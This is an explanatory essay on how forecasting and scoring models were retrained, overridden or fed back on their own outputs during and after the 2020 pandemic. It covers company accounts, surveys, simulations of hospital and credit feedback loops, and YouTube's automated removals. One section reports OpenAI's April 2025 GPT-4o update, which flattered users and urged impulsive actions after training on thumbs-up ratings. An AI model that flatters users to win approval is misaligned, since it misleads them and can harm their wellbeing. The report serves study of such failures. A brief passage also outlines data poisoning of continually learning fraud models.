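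Cai also describes several ideas that failed, which makes the account more credible than most company posts. Engineers expected older data to mislead the model, so they tried training it on fewer examples from before the pandemic. They separately tried using fewer from the volatile first weeks of restrictions. Each change either made no real difference or made the forecasts worse. Leaving out holidays had almost no effect.

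Training on pandemic data alone caused a different problem. The models often forecast too much demand, because orders had grown quickly during that period and the models learned to predict well above the recent level. Suppose orders grow by 5 per cent a week and a model learns to add 5 per cent to last week's figure. When growth stops, every forecast is 5 per cent too high until the model adjusts. The engineers tried removing some of the inputs on past demand, but this made the forecasts worse, presumably because the model needed those inputs to estimate current demand.

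By September 2020, DoorDash was sending half of its prediction requests to the new model and half to the old one. It planned to switch completely once it confirmed that business results were better. This split is close to the live comparison the hospital studies lacked, but Cai's account appeared before the outcome was known.

### Why both windows could be right

A short window follows changes quickly but gives noisier estimates, as in the smoothing example. The best length therefore depends on how long old data stay useful, which differed between the two tasks. Whether a shop has flour today depends mostly on what it received and sold in the last few days. Restaurant orders follow mealtimes, weekdays and seasons, and much of that pattern can remain even when total demand rises sharply. Eight weeks of data include only eight Fridays and nothing from the same season a year earlier.

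DoorDash also had less need for a short training window because its model's inputs already included recent demand. In the terms used for economic forecasts, those inputs updated the state, while the training data determined the relations. A year of data covered both calm and fast-growing periods, which may have kept the model from treating rapid growth as normal.

Instacart shortened its training window during the first shock, whereas DoorDash published its results six months after the shock began. A one-year window ending in August 2020 would contain more than five months of pandemic data, but one ending in late March would contain only about two weeks. DoorDash's results therefore don't show that a year would have been the best choice in the spring. Instacart didn't publish a comparison of different windows, so ten days may not have been the best choice for groceries either.

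Instacart later stopped relying on a single window. *How Instacart Modernized the Prediction of Real Time Availability* (2023) describes a system with three parts. The first estimates how often an item is usually in stock. It starts with the most recent records from the shop and adds older and more distant ones until it has enough. For bananas, a week of records from one shop may be enough, while a rarely bought product may need 180 days of records from the whole country. The second part estimates how far availability has recently moved from that level, using data from the last 12 hours to 30 days. The third uses the latest observation of an item, if it is no more than about ten hours old.

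Instacart reports that the new system did better than the old one in a live experiment, and that running it this way cut computing costs by about 80 per cent. It doesn't give figures for the gain in accuracy. The design resembles Ziel's mixture of long and short windows in the electricity competition.

### Google Maps and Stitch Fix

Google Maps forecasts traffic by combining live conditions with past patterns for each road. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of a Californian motorway where cars usually travel at 65 miles an hour in the early morning but at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. In lockdown, when worldwide traffic fell by up to half, live data could show that the road was clear. But a forecast for 50 minutes ahead still depended partly on the old pattern, and could have predicted a jam that no longer occurred.

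Google's engineers therefore changed the models to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over older ones. The software has since updated the patterns automatically as new data arrive, but people chose the period it favours, and they did so after the break. Lau's September 2020 post describes the change as recent.

A two-week window contains only two Monday afternoons, which would be too few for many forecasting tasks. Google can use such a short window because its users drive more than a billion kilometres a day, so busy roads produce plenty of data even in one afternoon. Quiet roads produce less, and a short window could make forecasts for them less reliable. Lau says that predictions have been accurate for over 97 per cent of trips, but gives no figures from before and after the change, so the effect of the change is unknown.

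At the clothing company Stitch Fix, software recommends clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes rose by 350 per cent in one quarter. According to the company's director of data science, Tatsiana Maskalevich, the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes themselves because the algorithms had fallen behind. The software kept making recommendations automatically, and the stylists, who could ignore them, made the first corrections. Pressman doesn't report what engineers changed in the models or how long the algorithms took to catch up.

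### Two explanations for steady fraud detection

Featurespace and Feedzai, which both sell software that detects fraudulent payments, reported steady results during the first lockdowns. Featurespace attributed its results to adaptation, while Feedzai stressed that it had not needed to adjust its models.

In *Only The Adaptive Survive*, Featurespace's founder, Excell, writes that the company's profiles of customer behaviour began adapting within 48 hours of lockdowns. Excell adds that the rate of fraud detection stayed stable, although payments made without a physical card were 81 per cent higher on 1 April 2020 than a month earlier. However, Heaven reported in May 2020 that engineers had to adjust the company's software for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools, which are unusual and expensive enough to look like fraud.

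Excell also told Heaven that the shock was milder for fraud models than for many others because people mostly kept some of their old habits and dropped the rest. The dropped habits included making large purchases and using unfamiliar shops, which tend to raise suspicion.

Feedzai left its models and alert thresholds unchanged. But its software updates each customer's profile in real time, for example by comparing the past week's spending with an average over six or eight weeks. Suppose a customer normally spends $500 a week and starts spending $1,000. An eight-week average rises to $750 after four weeks and $1,000 after eight. The model then treats the new spending as normal, although none of its parameters have changed.

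Featurespace's profiles may work in much the same way, since Excell says the profiles adapt but does not mention the model's parameters. If so, both companies used a static model with fresh inputs, and their accounts provide no evidence about online adaptation.

Feedzai's evidence is also hard to interpret. The company states that the number of alerts and the alert rate both stayed stable while transactions fell steeply, but this is impossible if the rate is the share of transactions that cause an alert. If transactions fall from 1,000,000 to 600,000 and the number of alerts stays at 1,000, the rate rises from 0.10 to 0.17 per cent. Feedzai adds that the amount of fraud stayed about the same, so a larger share of transactions must have been fraudulent. A stable alert rate would then have meant fewer alerts for the same amount of fraud.

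### What companies choose to publish

All these companies had reasons to publish good news. Featurespace and Feedzai were advertising their products, and the accounts by Instacart and DoorDash appeared on blogs that also advertise engineering jobs. Featurespace later promoted a fraud score it provides with the payment company TSYS. It reported a "net fraud reduction of 70%" among the score's users but did not explain what it compared them with.

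Selective publication can make a useless change look effective. Suppose 100 companies retrain a model and the retraining has no effect on average, but results improve at 50 of them by chance. If only those 50 write about it, readers see no failures and could wrongly conclude that retraining helped, even though every account is honest.

Companies also tend to act when results are at their worst, so some recovery is likely whatever they do. DoorDash's old model partly recovered without being replaced, and Instacart's shops restocked their shelves. Of the accounts described here, only DoorDash's gives figures for an old and a new model over the same period.

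Consultancies have the opposite incentive, because they sell help with failing models. Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge told Heaven about an Indian supplier of sauces whose stock-management system failed when bulk orders came in. About a year into the pandemic, Dan Simion of Capgemini told VentureBeat that clients were still struggling to retrain their models fast enough. One client, a frozen food company, faced different trends in different American states because the states were reopening at different speeds. Simion believed that consistent patterns would be hard to find until behaviour became more stable. Unstable behaviour is a plausible limit on what retraining can do, but neither consultant gave figures for model accuracy.

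### The Bank of England's survey

A survey can include companies that have nothing to advertise. In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks operating in the UK how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 17 British and nine foreign banks, which together held about 88 per cent of UK bank assets. It leaves out six insurers that also replied, because they were too few to represent their industry.

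Nine of the 26 banks (about 35 per cent) reported that the pandemic had harmed their models' performance. Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi (2021) add in a later article, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, that two banks (8 per cent) reported an improvement, leaving about 15 that reported neither.

These figures count banks rather than models, so a bank with one failing model out of 50 could give the same answer as a bank where most models had failed. The survey distinguished only small effects from large ones. Bholat and colleagues warn that the answers don't show how much the affected models mattered to the banks' business. Supervisors sent out the questions on behalf of the regulator, which may have made some banks reluctant to admit problems.

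August 2020 was also early to judge models that predict whether borrowers will repay. Many lenders were letting customers postpone mortgage payments, and these customers could not miss a payment until the postponement ended, so some of the outcomes needed to check the models were still unknown.

The survey provides little evidence about how banks responded, because it included no questions about whether they had retrained a model, switched one off or overruled its outputs. Bholat and colleagues write that models had to be recalibrated because of rising unemployment and postponed mortgage payments. They probably mean recalibration in a broader sense than correcting probabilities, and they don't report how many banks did it or whether it worked.

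Half of the banks surveyed considered machine learning and data science more important to their future than before the pandemic, and none considered them less important. But only 16 per cent had increased funding or staff for existing applications, and a similar share had reduced them. Some banks also had more trouble hiring and keeping skilled staff. Smaller banks made more use of outside suppliers, especially for collecting data and testing models. Few banks, then, had extra people to repair models, even though over a third reported worse performance.

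The Bank of England's follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), recommends checking models more continuously instead of relying on a fixed round of tests. It doesn't recommend that the models themselves keep changing.

### How often practitioners retrain

Later studies suggest that the timing of retraining usually depends on habit and convenience. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models in fields such as banking, advertising and autonomous vehicles. Some retrained their models every hour and others every few months, and none described a scientific procedure for choosing the interval.

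The engineers generally responded to distribution shift by training a new model on fresh data, rather than using the more specialised methods researchers have developed. When a model in use went wrong, several replaced it with a simpler model, an earlier version or a retrained one. Eighteen people can't represent a whole profession, but the interviews show how far ordinary practice was from software that updates itself without human decisions.

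Companies may also retrain for reasons other than distribution shift. *A Framework for Monitoring and Retraining Language Models in Real-World Applications* (Kasundra, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies collect more data over time and can use it to improve a model even if conditions haven't changed. A company that retrains every month may therefore not be trying to follow changes in behaviour, and its schedule may be poorly suited to a sudden change.

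Practice seems to have changed little since then. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports that companies still commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when a more complicated policy would do better. It also notes that many theoretical studies ignore the time engineers need to train, test and install a new model, during which the old one keeps making predictions. If this takes three days, there will be three days of outdated predictions even if an alarm goes off immediately.

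*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes responding to a shift by choosing whether to retrain the model, alert a person or go back to an earlier version. Practitioners already use all three responses. The earlier adaptive learning methods it reviews could keep updating a model after a bad change, but they had no built-in way to alert a person or restore an earlier version.

Many companies would also have struggled to update their models automatically. In *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed practitioners between January and April 2022 and analysed 188 complete responses from 25 countries. Most respondents had no automated system for retraining and redeploying models. The researchers recruited participants through partner companies and social media, so the sample may not be typical. They also asked about automated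 retraining only as an example of general good engineering practice, which makes the answers less precise.

The same survey found that many models in use had no monitoring. A company that doesn't monitor a model may not notice when the model's predictions get worse, and then it can't report the problem to a journalist or in a survey. Published accounts and surveys could therefore miss some of the worst failures of 2020.

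## When a model's outputs shape its next training data

In the tests and company accounts described so far, the data changed because people's behaviour changed. Data can also change because people act on a model's predictions. If engineers then train or judge the model on those data, they create a feedback loop. A static model can also change its surroundings, but only a model that updates learns from those changes.

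### A hospital example

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with the same blood results, and 400 of them die under ordinary care. A model fitted to their records gives each such patient a 40 per cent risk of death. The hospital then gives extra treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 25 per cent, which prevents half of the deaths. In the model's first year of use, 200 of the 1,000 patients die.

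The hospital retrains the model on that year's data. The new version estimates the risk for patients with these blood results at 20 per cent, which is below the threshold, so they no longer get the extra treatment and 400 die. The next retraining brings the estimate back to 40 per cent, and deaths fall to 200 again. Deaths keep alternating between 200 and 400 as long as the hospital retrains every year on the latest data. If the hospital had kept the original model, deaths would have stayed at 200.

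Each version is accurate for the year it was trained on but wrong for the year the hospital uses it. No estimate could be right, because 20 per cent of patients die if the estimate is above 25 per cent and 40 per cent die if it isn't.

Training on all past years makes the failure rarer but doesn't prevent it. After one year without the model and three years with it, the average death rate is exactly 25 per cent, so treatment stops for a year. This then repeats every four years. The hospital could also give the model a record of who received the extra treatment, but if every patient with these blood results gets it, recent data contain no untreated patients for comparison.

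### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people use the model with those parameters. Each retraining chooses the parameters that fit the data produced under the previous version:

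θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ) on cases z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to returns the same parameters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

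Suppose the doctors in the hospital example adjust treatment gradually to the predicted risk p, making the actual death rate 0.4 − 0.5p. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1, and here it is 0.5. Starting from 0.4, retraining gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.275, and settles at about 0.267. If the doctors use a fixed threshold instead, a tiny change in the estimate can move the death rate by 20 percentage points. No value of ε is large enough to describe that response, so the theorem doesn't apply.

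But a model that has settled down can be less safe than the original. The original estimate of 40 per cent became wrong once doctors acted on it, because only 20 per cent of patients then died. After retraining, the stable model's estimate is right, but 26.7 per cent of patients die, or 67 more per 1,000. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under a further assumption, a stable model is close to the one with the lowest possible prediction error, but in this example a lower prediction error means more deaths.

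If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *Performative Prediction* gives a counterexample for each, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), offers no guarantee for such cases. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition on γ. *Performative Prediction* also gives a guarantee for a model that takes one small step at a time, as in online adaptation, but it requires the data to respond even less to the model. That requirement is for the worst case, and small steps can settle where full retraining doesn't. If the death rate were 0.4 − p, full retraining would alternate between 0.4 and 0 forever, but moving only halfway each time would reach 0.2 and stay there.

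A bigger limitation for 2020 is the theory's assumption that a given model produces the same data whenever people use it. A hospital could use the same model in February and April of that year and get very different data. The theorem is therefore of little help in predicting how retraining behaves during a sudden change.

### Simulated feedback in intensive care

Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. A doctor who trusts the prediction gives palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the hospital records a death that appears to confirm the prediction.

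They simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, all from before the pandemic. About 10 per cent of the patients died. The simulation repeated these steps:

1. Set the alarm threshold so that the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of survivors.
2. Apply the model to a new batch of patients. If it wrongly flags a survivor and the doctor trusts it, change the recorded outcome to death.
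3. Update the model on the altered records and set the threshold again.

When doctors trusted every prediction, the share of survivors wrongly flagged in a separate test group kept rising, even though each new threshold was chosen to keep it at 20 per cent. For a logistic regression model, AUROC stayed level throughout, so it did not reveal the rise.

The methods that learned fastest from new data did worst. False alarms increased most when the model took a single step on the newest batch alone, and refitting on only the past year was also among the worst options. False alarms increased least when updates used all the data so far, including the original training data. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended refitting on the past year because this adapted fastest to a new records system in 2008. Favouring recent data also brought the large gains in the French electricity test,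 but a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand hardly affects how much people use. A method that works well there could be a poor choice for a model that guides treatment.

Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case, and it is an extreme one. Among 1,000 patients, 100 would normally die and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the 900 survivors. If all 180 then died, the first round would raise deaths from 100 to 280, which any hospital would notice. False alarms increased more slowly when doctors followed only some of the predictions. Leaving every flagged patient out of the updates worked best of the practical remedies, but it also removes the very patients from whom a model would need to learn about a new disease. (In the Toronto test, which didn't simulate feedback, training on all cases worked best.)

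Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated a loop like the one in the hospital example, in which treatment prevents the predicted deaths. They used records of 130,000 admissions in New York and Boston, none later than January 2020. To test retraining, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it on the altered outcomes. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 90 per cent of deaths.

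In the Boston data, preventing 5 per cent of the correctly predicted deaths was enough to make the retrained model worse. After one retraining, AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 657 false alarms for every 900 survivors instead of 504. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the hospital example. Performance stopped falling after two or three rounds of retraining.

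The loss after a single retraining seems to be at the high end. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the journal version of the study, specificity fell by 9 to 39 per cent after one retraining.

Prevented deaths may also explain only part of the decline. Vaid and colleagues assumed that 1 per cent of the survivors whom the model correctly rated as low-risk would die of neglect. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, preventing 5 per cent of the predicted deaths changes four or five outcomes, and neglect changes about as many. When the simulation prevented ten times as many deaths, average specificity was only a little lower, at 0.41 instead of 0.48. Much of the decline may therefore come from the assumed deaths from neglect, whose rate stayed the same.

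A hospital can't avoid the problem entirely by never retraining its models. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicted kidney injury, which also prevented some later deaths, then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict death. If doctors prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. Removing the affected patients from the data, or marking them in it, did not fully repair this damage or the damage from retraining. Both remedies also require hospitals to know which patients a prediction affected. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that the researchers want hospitals to start recording this.

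Neither study measured feedback in a working hospital, and neither used data from the pandemic. The hospital models observed in 2020 were static, so they couldn't learn from their own effects, though they may have altered the records used to train later models. The problem also arises in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses it for a score used across Scotland, because family doctors could see the previous version's predictions and act on them while developers were building the new one. But the simulations show only what feedback could do to a model that updates, and direct measurements from 2020 are missing.

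### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Feedback can also mislead the people or software that decide whether a model needs updating. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a hospital introduces a model once and never retrains it. In the paper's example, a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all patients with advanced cancer decides to limit it to those the model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment, even though they needed it most because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

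In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, as do 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. A model that predicts survival from tumour type alone has an AUROC of 0.60. If the hospital then withdraws radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 of them survive, the AUROC rises to 0.71, so the model appears more accurate even though 20 more patients have died.

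The reverse can happen if doctors give extra treatment to patients at high risk. If the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then it hasn't changed treatment for anyone whom the change would have affected. (A model used only to plan beds could stay well calibrated and still be useful.)

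This is a serious problem for software that retrains a model whenever its accuracy drops. Such a program could leave the harmful radiotherapy model alone and retrain a model that was saving lives, like the one in the hospital example. The proofs cover only a simple case, with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They also assume that the mix of patients stays the same, which it didn't in 2020. But one counterexample is enough to show that stable accuracy doesn't prove a model is safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

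### What credit models could learn from pandemic relief

Credit models faced a different problem, because governments and lenders changed the outcomes directly. American unemployment reached almost 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, which would normally mean many more missed payments. Instead, the share of debts in arrears fell from 3 to 1.8 per cent (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). Many borrowers had payment holidays, which let them skip about $86 billion in payments by May 2021, and many also received relief money.

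Credit files recorded the skipped payments as if borrowers had made them. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports New York Fed research on the effect on credit scores, which rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who took a mortgage holiday but only seven for those who didn't. A model trained on such files could learn that losing a job hardly matters, or that risky borrowers are safe.

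Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, measured how much the parameters of a model of American car loans changed as they repeatedly refitted it with newly available data. In the 2006 version, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment increased the risk of default by 16 per cent, compared with only 3 per cent in the versions after 2020. For a five-point rise, the 2006 version predicts that the risk will more than double, while the later ones predict an increase of about 16 per cent. A lender using a later version could be badly prepared for a recession without government support.

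The model's pre-pandemic parameters were not accurate either. With them, it forecast that about 5 per cent of loans would default over 2020 and 2021, but about 4 per cent did. The effect of unemployment on defaults had also weakened during the recession of 2007 to 2009, and payment holidays explained only part of the later change. Some of what the refitted model learned may therefore be true. Nobody can tell from the data alone how much will last, because that depends partly on what governments do in the next recession.

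*From one extreme to another*, a trade press article, reports that credit models led banks to set aside too much money for losses in 2020. Within about a year, during the recovery, the same models produced loss estimates that lenders considered too low.

Models whose parameters were left alone were also exposed to the inflated credit scores, which many credit models use as an input. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) calculated arrears for the third quarter of 2023 twice, grouping borrowers once by their recent scores and once by their scores at the end of 2019. The table shows the percentage of loan balances in arrears. Subprime borrowers have the lowest scores and prime borrowers the highest.

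| Group | Car loans, recent scores | Car loans, 2019 scores | Credit cards, recent scores | Credit cards, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 15.2 | 10.4 | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| Near prime | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Prime | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| All borrowers | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The totals match because they cover the same loans. Many people had moved out of the subprime group during the pandemic, and those who remained were riskier on average. For credit cards, the near-prime group had also become riskier, presumably because some of the people who joined it weren't as safe as their new scores suggested. A static model that had learned what a near-prime score meant in 2019 would have underestimated near-prime borrowers' credit card arrears. For car loans, a near-prime score meant almost the same risk as before.

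In April 2021, before any reversal appeared in the outcomes, staff at the Federal Reserve (2021) warned that the gains in credit scores would probably reverse once relief ended, unless employment recovered strongly or something else kept borrowers paying. A lender could have used that warning to give less weight to loans from the relief period. An automatic update could not make that adjustment because its data did not show that the good results were temporary. Similarly, DoorDash's models forecast too many orders after training on months of rapid growth.

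Upstart, an American company whose software assesses loan applicants for banks and investors, reported that defaults on its platform were about 50 per cent lower than before the pandemic while government support lasted. From late 2021 they returned to their old level and in some cases exceeded it. For example, a model trained only on a period when 5 per cent of a group defaulted, instead of the usual 10, would have predicted half the losses that occurred once defaults returned to their old level.

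In its report on the second quarter of 2022, Upstart compared institutional investors' returns with a target of about 8 per cent a year. Of the 17 quarterly groups of loans since 2018, 12 had beaten the target so far, and the company expected five to miss it. Upstart argued that the real test of a credit model is whether it separates safe borrowers from risky ones, and that investors shouldn't blame the model for the state of the economy. But that test covers only how well the model ranks borrowers, and investors lose money if defaults are higher than predicted.

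Upstart later developed an index of how economic conditions affect repayment, which it described as part of a major upgrade to its model. In a funding update, Upstart also said the model now assumed a slowing economy and rising unemployment over the next two years. The index resembles the separate COVID factor in the New York Fed's nowcast, because both are meant to keep temporary conditions from changing what the model has learned about everything else.

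In a feedback loop, the lender's own decisions change the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, which makes a default more likely. The relief case doesn't fit this definition, because relief would have lowered defaults even if no lender had used a model, and a lender could have made the same mistake by training on another company's loans.

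Relief may nevertheless have started such loops. The Philadelphia Fed (2024) found signs that people who moved into a better score category during the pandemic gained access to more credit, including higher card limits. The extra debt could later have affected whether they repaid, but these figures don't show how much. If a retrained model approves too many risky borrowers, their defaults will eventually correct it, but if it rejects too many safe ones, the lender never finds out that they would have repaid.

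### How attackers can influence a model that keeps learning

Feedback can also be deliberate. Loan applicants can try to game a static model, for example by changing how many credit lines they have open, and Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining in response to such behaviour. An applicant who games a static model can change only their own result, but someone who supplies false data to a model that learns from live data may be able to change its predictions for everyone. Security researchers call this data poisoning. A fraudster could make many small, harmless payments that resemble a planned fraud, so that the model learns to treat the pattern as normal.

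Exponential smoothing shows why fast learning increases the risk. Suppose a model correctly estimates an average of 100, and an attacker then replaces 5 per cent of each day's reports with false values of 200, raising the daily average to 105. After a week, the estimate has risen by almost the full 5 units if a = 0.5, but by only 2.6 if a = 0.1. If the attack lasts a single day, the fast model's estimate rises by 2.5 and the slow one's by 0.5. The fast model also recovers sooner, but distorting the estimate for one day may be enough for the attacker's purpose.

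To protect a model from misleading data, engineers can limit how much any one user affects an update, or ignore data that look very unusual. Ignoring unusual data conflicts with the purpose of adapting in a sudden crisis, because the true data look unusual too. A filter that rejected implausible shopping patterns in March 2020 would have rejected most of what the model needed to learn. Testing each update on trusted data first is safer, but there may be very little trusted data just after a sudden change.

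### OpenAI's reversal of a ChatGPT update

User feedback can degrade a model even when nobody intends it to. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

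OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they receive high scores. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and didn't measure how much each change contributed.

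Testing before release did not stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to showing that people were rewarding the wrong thing. An automatic rule based on those results would presumably have approved the update too.

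OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's flattery was clearly a problem, and that night staff changed its standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a planned update that people had reviewed, not online adaptation, and it didn't follow a sudden change in the outside world. But it shows how quickly a company can undo a bad update if it has kept the old model and people are watching how the new one behaves.

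## What people did: overruling, replacing and restoring human judgement

OpenAI's staff could repair the ChatGPT update because they had kept a better version. In the spring of 2020, restoring an earlier model rarely helped because its training data was even older, so people had to intervene in other ways. Heaven reported some of the first examples in MIT Technology Review on 11 May 2020, drawing mainly on people who sold or maintained machine-learning systems.

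### Manual corrections in the spring of 2020

Some people changed a model's inputs. Rael Cline's consultancy, Nozzle, advises Amazon sellers whose software bids automatically for advertising space. Cline told Heaven that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an advertisement would buy the product, so Nozzle was discussing with its customers how to make their software account for it.

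An invented example shows why updating alone would not have been enough. Suppose a seller earns $20 per sale. Half of its products still arrive within two days, and 10 per cent of clicks on them lead to a sale. The other half now take three weeks, and only 4 per cent of clicks on them lead to a sale. A click is therefore worth $2.00 for the first group and $0.80 for the second. A model retrained on the latest sales, but without delivery times, would use the average rate of 7 per cent and value every click at $1.40. The seller would then pay too much to advertise the slow products and lose ad auctions for the fast ones.

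Other companies overrode their models' outputs. Phrasee, a London company whose software writes marketing emails, banned phrases such as "going viral" and "party wear", some cheerful emojis, and wording that might cause anxiety, such as "stock up". Retraining might have had the opposite effect, because if frightened customers were more likely to click on "stock up", a model rewarded for clicks would have learned to use the phrase more.

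Amazon usually favours sellers whose orders it delivers itself. In the spring of 2020, according to Cline, Amazon's algorithms appeared to favour sellers who made their own deliveries, which reduced the load on its warehouses. Cline was judging from the outside, but thought such a change would be hard to make without manual intervention.

Heaven's article describes no clear case of someone changing a threshold. The closest is Featurespace's adjustment for purchases of garden equipment, which could have been a changed threshold or a separate rule. The article also describes no company stopping a system, but elsewhere the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts and the New York Fed suspended its nowcast. Experts overrode outputs when they corrected EDF's electricity forecasts.

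None of the companies gave figures for how well their corrections worked, and several of the people interviewed sold the kind of supervision they recommended. Adaptive models in the French electricity tests followed the fall in demand without any information about the lockdown, so Cline's claim that "an algorithm would never pick some of this stuff up" is too strong as a general rule. But Phrasee and Amazon had changed what they wanted the software to do, rather than corrected its predictions, and it could not have learned that decision from data on past clicks and sales.

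### YouTube with fewer reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent home many of the people who review posts and relied more on automated removal. This was close to a natural experiment, because an outside event had taken people out of the process and researchers could compare results before and after. Users' behaviour was changing at the same time.

Normally, YouTube's software flags videos that may break the rules, and reviewers decide what to do with them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) states that every quarter, reviewers find that millions of flagged videos don't break the rules. With far fewer reviewers, the company could flag fewer videos and leave more harmful ones online, or let the software remove videos that nobody had checked. It chose the second, knowing that the software would also remove harmless videos.

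The table combines figures from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), Tubefilter (2020), MyJoyOnline and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The number of reinstated videos for early 2020 is estimated from the success rate.

| | October – December 2019 | January – March 2020 | April – June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
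| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 108,779 | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 23,471 | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, appeals rose by about 160,000 and successful appeals by about 120,000. If the first 166,000 appeals in the second quarter succeeded at the first-quarter rate, about three-quarters of the additional ones succeeded. The software was clearly removing many videos that a reviewer would have left online.

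The total number of mistakes is much harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstated videos are roughly a minimum, because fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal. If half of all removals had been wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, there would have been 5.7 million mistakes. That is probably far too high, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. This was a sensible way to limit the damage, but it gave people less reason to appeal.

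YouTube accepted the most wrongful removals in the areas where it considered leaving a harmful video up most dangerous. Removals for suspected violent extremism or harm to children more than tripled. Child safety accounted for 33.5 per cent of all removals in the second quarter, ahead of spam at 28.3 per cent. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

It is less clear whether viewers were any safer. YouTube has reviewers judge a sample of videos to estimate what share of views goes to videos that break its rules. Dave (2021) reported for Reuters that this share was steady over the six quarters to the end of 2020. In the final quarter it was between 0.16 and 0.18 per cent, according to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. Nearly doubling the number of removals therefore didn't noticeably reduce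 how often people watched such videos.

Hardly anyone may have watched most of the additional videos. Or people may have uploaded more harmful videos, with the extra removals keeping pace. The share might also have risen if YouTube had flagged less. The company publishes no figures that would separate these possibilities, and it had not committed to an external audit when Dave reported on the measure.

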